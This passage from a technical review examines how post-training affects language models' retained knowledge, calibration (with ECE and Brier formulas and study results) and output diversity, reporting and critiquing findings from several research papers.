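### Different prompts for the two models

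Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, while the post-trained models got instructions and no examples. This was reasonable, since forgetting looked far worse when they tested the code-specialised base models with a chat template and no examples, largely because those models buried their answers in code. But examples can also show a model how to interpret a question. For instance, the choice of which film is most "similar" to four others is partly a matter of convention, so a model given solved cases has an advantage. This may explain some of the culture losses.

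The setup probably inflates the gains in mathematics. Seven of the nine tests in that column are MMLU subjects, where the base models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while the post-trained models reasoned step by step.

Gains are even larger on a separate group of six tests with free-form mathematics answers, at around 50 points for the R1-Distill models and QwQ. But the base scores on these tests look too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a ceiling of 10.3% on the group, which includes Math-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3% on Math-500, which would put its average across the six tests above 10.3% even if it got every question on the other five wrong.

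The paper accepts that corrected forgetting may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that backward transfer often reflects better elicitation rather than new knowledge.

### Losses without sampling

Scoring by probability avoids random flips. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in a pair differ by one inflection, as in "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

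Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 14.5% of the pairs after post-training and gained 2.9%. Losses outnumbered gains in all six model families, with loss-to-gain ratios ranging from 1.4 in Qwen 3.5 to 5 in Gemma 4. The lost pairs tended to be those on which the base model had only a weak preference.

These flips are real changes in the probabilities, but the conditions again differed. The base models saw the sentences as plain text, while the post-trained models saw them inside a chat template. When Chen and Jumelet instead asked the models which sentence was correct, Gemma 4's average loss across languages shrank from 9.5 points to 2. The post-trained model can still identify most of the grammatical sentences, though its probabilities are less reliable. Judging grammar is also very different from reasoning, so the result supports the method of counting flips more than any claim about mathematics or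 logic.

### Why older studies found heavy forgetting

Research on continual learning had led people to expect much worse. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in sequence: simplifying text, writing empathetic dialogue, asking questions, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. Training on each task included no data from the earlier ones.

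LLaMA-7B's score on MMLU fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, about what random guessing would give. By the ceiling formula, it had truly known 16% of the answers and ended with none. The score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, fell less, from 39.3% to 29.9%. Luo and colleagues took this as a sign that broad instruction tuning protects a model. In their other pair, however, the instruction-tuned model, BLOOMZ-7.1B, had a larger relative drop than its base model, BLOOM.

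They also found that forgetting grew with model size, the opposite of Harmon and colleagues' trend. They measured forgetting as the average drop as a percentage of the starting score. On MMLU, BLOOMZ-1.1B fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and BLOOMZ-7.1B from 33.1% to 25.6%. Both ended near chance, so the larger model shows more forgetting mostly because it started with a higher score.

Differences in training probably explain most of the gap between the two studies. A developer's post-training usually mixes many kinds of task, whereas training on five narrow tasks in a row gives a model no practice at anything else. Harmon and colleagues' results fit this explanation. OpenMath2, a Llama model trained on mathematics, forgot 28.8% of the questions, and two models trained for code forgot 14.9% and 17.7%. The OpenThinker models, trained on broader data, forgot between 2.9% and 12.6%. Some of the loss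 comes from answer format, since the code models sometimes put answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the test required a letter.

A model trained on broad data can still lose abilities. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants on general data mixed with either legal or medical data. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on a measure of how well its abilities hold up across languages. Counting flips on MMLU-Pro would not have revealed that loss, because the test doesn't measure it. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size.

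The type of training may matter too. In their experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did more harm than DPO, and *Retaining by Doing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT in both Llama and Qwen models. Harmon and colleagues saw no clear difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but the finished models they compared also had different starting points and data, which could easily have masked a difference between the two methods.

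## Calibration after post-training

A post-trained model could answer the same questions correctly as its base model and still be harder to rely on. Suppose the base model is 90% sure of some answers and 60% sure of others, while the post-trained model is 99% sure of them all. A doctor or programmer can no longer tell from the model's confidence which answers to check. Accuracy scores and counts of forgotten questions don't measure this loss of calibration. The evidence for this harm is stronger than for most other harms of post-training, but its size varies a lot between model families and with how researchers measure confidence.

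### Scoring calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, and likewise at every other level. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

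Here N is the number of answers, M is the number of bins, and |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m. The Brier score does without bins. It averages the squared distance between the confidence in each answer, pᵢ, and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. In the table, three imaginary models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 72 right.

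| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 answers (48 right), 60% on 40 answers (24 right) | 0.06 | 0.1980 |
| B | 99% on every answer | 0.27 | 0.2745 |
| C | 72% on every answer | 0 | 0.2016 |

Model A is ten points too confident on 60 answers and perfectly calibrated on the other 40, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Model C has a perfect ECE, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't help identify the wrong ones. C's Brier score is slightly worse than A's because that score also improves when a model is more confident on the answers it gets right. AUC measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

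### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers can measure a model's confidence on a multiple-choice test by reading the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token. They can also show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability it gives to "true", a method called P(True). They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as a rating from "very low" to "very high". Finally, they can sample many answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and count how many agree.

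These methods can give different results for the same model. Someone chatting with an assistant sees only its text, so stated confidence matters most to them. A program that decides when to pass a question to a person may be able to use the model's probabilities.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found none in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

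### GPT-4 and LLaMA in 2023

The calibration plot in OpenAI's GPT-4 report showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was much worse after RLHF. The plot compared only the start and end of post-training, so it can't show which stage did the damage, even though many later papers cite it as evidence that RLHF damages calibration.

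GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions from US medical licensing exams. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* reports that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. At similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

Later in 2023, Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured ECE during each stage of training in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* and attributed most of the harm to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B separately on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. Both datasets generally made calibration worse, and more passes through the data made it worse still. Alpaca did more harm, which Zhu and colleagues suspect was because its answers were too alike. When they applied RLHF to the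 Alpaca-trained model, ECE barely changed.

That last result is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. To save computing power, the team ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage to calibration. The model was also badly calibrated before RLHF began.

### Six pairs with and without the chat template

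Post-training changes a model's weights, but people also use the post-trained model inside a chat template. Most earlier comparisons changed both at once. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated them by testing six post-trained models on MMLU questions, once with the base model's plain prompt and once with the chat template. It measured the probabilities each model gave to the four answer letters.

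| MMLU | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, post-trained with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
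| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1 | 72.9 | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with training, then to 0.22 when the template was added, so training accounts for about five sixths of the increase. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.15 to 0.23, even though the models answered more questions correctly.

In both Llama pairs, the template added about as much error as the training did, while in the smaller Qwen pair it added almost nothing. The template prompt was also worded slightly differently, so some of the effect may come from the wording.

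The test was probably small. Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracy figures are exact fractions of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. On a test of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.04 or 0.05, because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the confidence. Most of the base models are therefore hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones. The template's average effect of 0.03 is also small compared with the noise, though it was in the same direction in all six pairs. The rise of 0.13 from training is much too large for chance to explain.

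The researchers then asked the models for their confidence in other ways. They showed each model the four options one at a time and asked how likely each was to be correct.

| Average ECE, six pairs | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Rating in words | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

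These figures are not comparable with those in the previous table, where the high values for Gemma only make sense if the team scored the option each model chose. Here, three of every four answers shown were wrong, so a model that always said 95% would have an ECE of 0.70. Base and post-trained models can still be compared fairly with each other, and the post-trained models were worse by every method. The base models were also poor at stating a percentage, so a model can have good option probabilities and still state its confidence badly.

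### More confidence in an answer shown as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with ratings in words.

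The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn rather than letting the models choose, so the extra confidence came from the answer's place in the conversation and small differences in wording, such as "your answer" instead of "the answer". Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. On average, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's message.

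The team suggests that a model treats text in the assistant's turn as something it would have written only if it was confident. This is the reverse of sycophancy, in which a model agrees too readily with the user. GPT-5.2, which has no public base model, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

The proposed remedy is to move an answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is in it. This lowered average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with ratings. However, ECE tends to fall whenever an overconfident model becomes less confident in all its answers. The paper's plots show little difference between confidence in right and wrong answers, so the remedy may correct average confidence without helping users find errors. It also improved calibration on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options, usually by less,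 but the same objection applies.

### The same accuracy with ten times the error

Hu and colleagues also measured calibration in the MMLU-Pro tests discussed earlier, which covered seven pairs of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

| MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, post-trained (%) | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
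| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Average accuracy barely changed after post-training, from 33.6% to 33.7%, while average ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.51. The models' confidence must therefore have changed. Hu and colleagues observed this on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after post-training.

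When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the post-trained Gemma 3 27B, this formula gives an average confidence of about 96% on MMLU-Pro and, from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' figures, about 99% on MMLU, even though its accuracy on the two tests differs by 27 points. The model's confidence in an answer letter hardly changes with the difficulty of the questions, which is a more serious failure than being overconfident by a fixed amount.

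Both studies also found larger losses in Gemma than in Llama. After post-training, Hu and colleagues measured an ECE on GPQA of 0.60 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B. Any of the many differences between the developers' recipes could be the cause.

These results apply when a model has to name an answer letter immediately. In normal use, an assistant can write out its reasoning first, and Hu and colleagues did not measure confidence after reasoning. Post-training did make the option probabilities less calibrated, but a user may never see them.

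### Predictions that should be uncertain

A model that knows a subject should be confident when answering exam questions about it, but even an excellent forecaster would often be unsure of someone's income given only a few facts about them. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gave models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in US Census data and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

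The base models were also poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.14 to 0.25, because they gave most people a probability near 50% when the facts supported a stronger prediction. Post-trained models tended to give probabilities near 0 or 1. The Llama 3 70B base model was underconfident by 7 percentage points on average, and its post-trained version was overconfident by 22. Both had an AUC of 0.86, meaning they were equally good at ranking people with high incomes above people with low incomes.

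Across the eight pairs, average ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.33 after post-training, but two small Gemma pairs account for most of the increase. The post-trained Gemma models confidently predicted a high income for nearly everyone. In the other six pairs, average ECE rose only from 0.21 to 0.23, and it fell in two of them. On this task, post-training mostly replaced underconfidence with overconfidence, both of which raise ECE.

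When Cruz and colleagues asked the models for a numerical probability instead of a letter, the average ECE of the eight post-trained models fell to 0.21, about the same as the base models' average. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Most post-trained models could therefore express uncertainty better by stating a number than through the probabilities they assigned to A and B, though their rankings became slightly less accurate.

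### Does asking for a percentage help?

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study, also found that asking a model to state its confidence can improve calibration. It tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, science questions and common misconceptions. On the science questions, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.256 when confidence was measured by agreement among ten sampled answers, 0.234 when the model gave one answer with a percentage, and 0.065 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern. The benefit was less consistent for Llama 2, and on two of the three tests a single percentage was worse than agreement among samples for the first Claude model.

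Tian and colleagues compared ways of reading confidence from assistants. They did not test whether an assistant states its confidence better than its base model does, so their finding need not conflict with the 2026 results, in which stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61. They also found that RLHF generally made Llama 70B's own probabilities less well calibrated, so they agree that the loss exists.

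The prompts also differed. A model that lists four guesses has to divide its confidence among them, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each option separately, so the models could give every option a high percentage. A stated percentage can therefore be useful if the prompt makes the model consider alternatives, but it does not reliably recover the base model's calibration.

### Why predicting text produces calibration

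Base models are well calibrated even though nobody trains them to report their confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this calibration follows from cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the text that came next.

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. A simple adjustment could therefore lower a badly calibrated model's loss, and long training should already have made such adjustments.

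Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind remains. They assume, with partial theoretical support, that pretraining brings a model close to that point. For answers longer than one token, their theory also requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, because otherwise it cannot adjust its first words accordingly.

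Researchers tested calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with up to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question and measuring how many agreed. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Chain-of-thought reasoning often broke this calibration in mathematics, even in base models. A model usually can't predict the answer to a long calculation before working through it. On GSM8K, base models using chain of thought were underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the rest reach many different wrong ones, the measured confidence is only 60%, although the most common answer is right. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on a set of mostly competition-level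 problems. Calibration figures from immediate answers therefore can't be applied to reasoning models.

### Why rewards produce overconfidence

A reward changes what it pays the model to do. Take the same questions, on which one answer is right 60% of the time and the other 40%, and suppose the model can't tell the two cases apart. If it gives the first answer with probability q and earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

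$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

Expected reward is highest when q is 1, so the best policy is to give the more likely answer every time. Training with cross-entropy would settle at 60%. The KL penalty in RLHF reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by e², which raises its probability from 60% to about 92%.

This explains why DPO and reinforcement learning can harm calibration, but SFT, like pretraining, also uses cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the SFT version was better. This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who blamed instruction tuning. But the theory predicts calibration only on text like the training data, and only when the model has learned general patterns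 rather than memorised answers. Zhu and colleagues trained repeatedly on a small set of similar answers, which could easily break both conditions. SFT can therefore harm calibration a lot or very little, depending on the data and the length of training.

Reward models may also give higher rewards to confident language. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) paired identical answers, adding a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, even when people had rejected the answer. A model trained on such rewards would learn to state high confidence whether or not it is right.

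In Leng and colleagues' main experiment, though, ordinary PPO did not consistently worsen calibration. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after PPO than in the SFT model in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74% while stated confidence stayed close to 100%. The SFT model was already so overconfident that PPO had little room to increase its overconfidence.

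### Tests that reward a guess

The way tests are scored may also encourage overconfidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores higher on average than declining to answer. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score higher on average only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

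"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper argues that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to favour models that guess. The argument about incentives is convincing, but the paper does not measure how much of the overconfidence after post-training these incentives cause.

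A well-calibrated model can still make things up. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. A calibrated model can make as many mistakes as an overconfident one, but its confidence helps users judge which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Repairing calibration

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's probabilities without changing its weights. It uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, and researchers choose the temperature, T, using questions with known answers. With two options and T = 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%.

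Temperature scaling never changes which option the model ranks first, so it can't improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues also object that it needs labelled questions for each task, and they preferred to average the weights of the base and post-trained models. Temperature scaling may also not be enough on its own. For a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with DPO, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.195 to 0.113, while further training aimed at calibration lowered it to 0.024. Such training needs a second goal, because when the researchers trained only to reduce ECE, the error fell almost to zero but accuracy was 25%, equivalent to random guessing.

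A base model can also replace the labelled questions. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct that of a post-trained model. The base model can come from a different family. With Gemma 3 12B as the base model, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.07.

Developers can try to prevent the damage during SFT with label smoothing. Normally, the training target gives the correct next token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. With a smoothing rate of β and a vocabulary of K tokens, the targets become

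$$1-\beta+\frac{\beta}{K}\;\text{ for the correct token},\qquad \frac{\beta}{K}\;\text{ for each other token}$$

Label smoothing reduces how much training rewards extreme confidence. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that it lowered calibration error after SFT in Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model much more than the 3- and 1-billion-parameter versions. They attribute the difference to small models with large vocabularies having less capacity to become overconfident.

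For reinforcement learning, Leng and colleagues changed the reward itself. In one of their methods, the model states a confidence s between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the reward becomes

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, and Δ is a running average of recent rewards. High confidence raises the reward for a better-than-average answer and lowers it for a worse one. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this method cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, with similar accuracy. But the model's confidence was barely better than before at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.58.

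The same limitation appears in corrections to newer models. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), GPT-5-mini's stated confidence on one dataset had an ECE of 0.329. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.136, and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve relating confidence to accuracy, reduced it to 0.031. But the Brier score after Platt scaling was still 0.235, close to the 0.25 a model would score by always saying 50%. The corrected confidence matched accuracy on average but gave little help in deciding which answers to trust.

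## Output diversity after post-training

An overconfident model is usually also repetitive. If it puts 99% of its probability on one answer, it will give that answer nearly every time. Repetition does no harm in arithmetic as long as the answer is right, but it matters more to a writer who wants ten different story ideas, or to a researcher who wants a model to stand in for a hundred survey respondents. Several research groups have found less variety after post-training. It is harder to tell which stage removes it and how much of the lost variety was just mistakes.

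### Different words, same meaning

The simplest measures of diversity count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words. One model, asked where to go on holiday, might answer "Go to Rome", "Go to Peru" and "Go to Kenya". Five of these nine words are distinct. Another model might answer "Try Rome", "Visit Italy's capital" and "Spend a week in the Eternal City". All twelve of these words are distinct, but all three answers suggest the same place.

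To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For K answers with embeddings e₁ to e_K, semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between pairs:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

It is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. Researchers put the similarities in a K-by-K table, divide by K, and calculate the table's eigenvalues λᵢ. These add up to 1 and describe how the answers are spread over independent directions of meaning. The score is

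$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

If 16 answers split evenly between two unrelated ideas, D is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If 15 are identical and one is unrelated, D is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26.

Embedding distance agrees fairly well with human judgement. In *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026), it separated more diverse sets of human-written answers from less diverse ones with 89.7% accuracy. The paper's own measure reached 84.6% on the same test. It is based on how hard the last answer in a set is for a base model to predict from the earlier ones, since similar answers make each other predictable.

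Embeddings can still miss important differences. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. Some researchers therefore add a classifier that checks whether the answers contradict each other.

### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and also tested existing instruction-following models built on the same base model. Each model wrote 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

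The RLHF models' answers to a single prompt were substantially less varied than the SFT models' answers. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike. But the RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar material, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, so the team described a trade-off between generalisation and diversity. Because the comparison starts after SFT, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

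### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity at every stage. They tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models, which the developers trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summaries and stories. The team removed the reasoning traces before measuring diversity, so the results describe only the final answers.

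| Average semantic diversity, % of the base model's | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct lines both lost about two thirds of the base model's diversity, but at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss happened during SFT, which used 2.3 million answers written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, and DPO then removed much of the diversity that was left. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, not only the training method, affects when diversity is lost.

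However, Instruct's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level, which is good evidence that SFT doesn't have to narrow a model. But because Instruct's SFT didn't start from the base model, its 38% loss is not an estimate of what broad SFT data would do to a fresh base model. All 13 versions also belong to one family and have the same size.

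The loss of diversity, measured by Vendi score, varies between tasks. XSum tests one-sentence news summaries, PRISM contains prompts about contested topics, and IFEval tests whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit.

| Effective number of different answers out of 16 | Base | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
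| XSum | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| PRISM | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| IFEval | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| MATH, geometry | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

On the story task, the n-gram score, which measures word variety, rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's n-gram score may be low partly because the model repeats itself within a long story, which reduces the number of distinct phrases without making the stories more alike. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time.

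RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO because most of these models had barely improved. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that has changed little will keep most of its diversity, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone could match Think's accuracy without a similar loss.

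Khoriaty and colleagues used their own measure of diversity on the older OLMo 2 7B and found that it fell at every stage, from SFT through DPO to RLVR. This supports the overall finding, but not the Think line's small recovery during reinforcement learning.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) gives more direct evidence about SFT. It trained Qwen3 models on either diverse or similar solutions, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both groups. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on diverse solutions still used more varied wording in their correct answers. The measure counted pairs of neighbouring words, so it doesn't show that the models used more methods to solve the problems.

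Longer SFT can also lower token entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its next-token probabilities. In *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026), extending SFT from a moderate to an excessive length reduced token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024, while accuracy on Math-500 rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. Token entropy differs from the variety of whole answers, however, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

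### How much of the lost variety was mistakes?

If a base model gives one right answer and five different wrong ones, and post-training removes the wrong ones, diversity falls but nobody has lost anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this from real narrowing on six tasks where software can check the answers. They measured diversity once over all answers (Dₐ) and once over correct answers only (D_c). The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

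$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}}-D_c^{\text{post}}}{D_a^{\text{base}}-D_a^{\text{post}}}$$

They estimate this share at 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on MBPP's short Python problems, and under 10% on HumanEval. This order makes sense because thousands of different texts can satisfy a word limit, so most of the variety on IFEval was legitimate, whereas many of the base model's varied programs didn't work.

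The exact percentages are less certain, because scores in the paper's appendix give higher values. On MBPP, Dₐ fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, and D_c fell from 0.196 to 0.064. The share is therefore 0.132/0.202, or 65%, for Think, and it is 62% for Instruct. On IFEval, the shares are 95% for Think and 91% for Instruct.

The HumanEval figure is the weakest. In one table, 18% of the base model's answers are correct, but in another it solves only 14% of the problems with 16 attempts at each. These can't both be true under the same grading, since every correct answer belongs to a solved problem.

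The method also compares models on different sets of questions, because D_c includes only questions that a model answered correctly at least twice. For the base model, these are probably the easier ones. If correct answers to easy questions are more alike, the method underestimates the variety of the base model's correct answers, and therefore how much variety post-training removed.

Even with these problems, the removal of errors doesn't fully explain the loss of diversity on IFEval and in mathematics. Correct answers also become less varied, which affects how much a model gains from repeated attempts.

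### Removing the template or the reasoning

Some of the narrowing depends on how people prompt the model. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five post-trained models the same instructions with and without the chat template. The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B's semantic diversity rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. When the team asked a model for random news 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science news, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics.

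Special tokens caused only part of the loss of diversity. Replacing them with meaningless ones increased diversity only modestly, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" kept it well below that of the bare instruction. Raising the sampling temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative increased diversity on most tasks but made book recommendations less varied.

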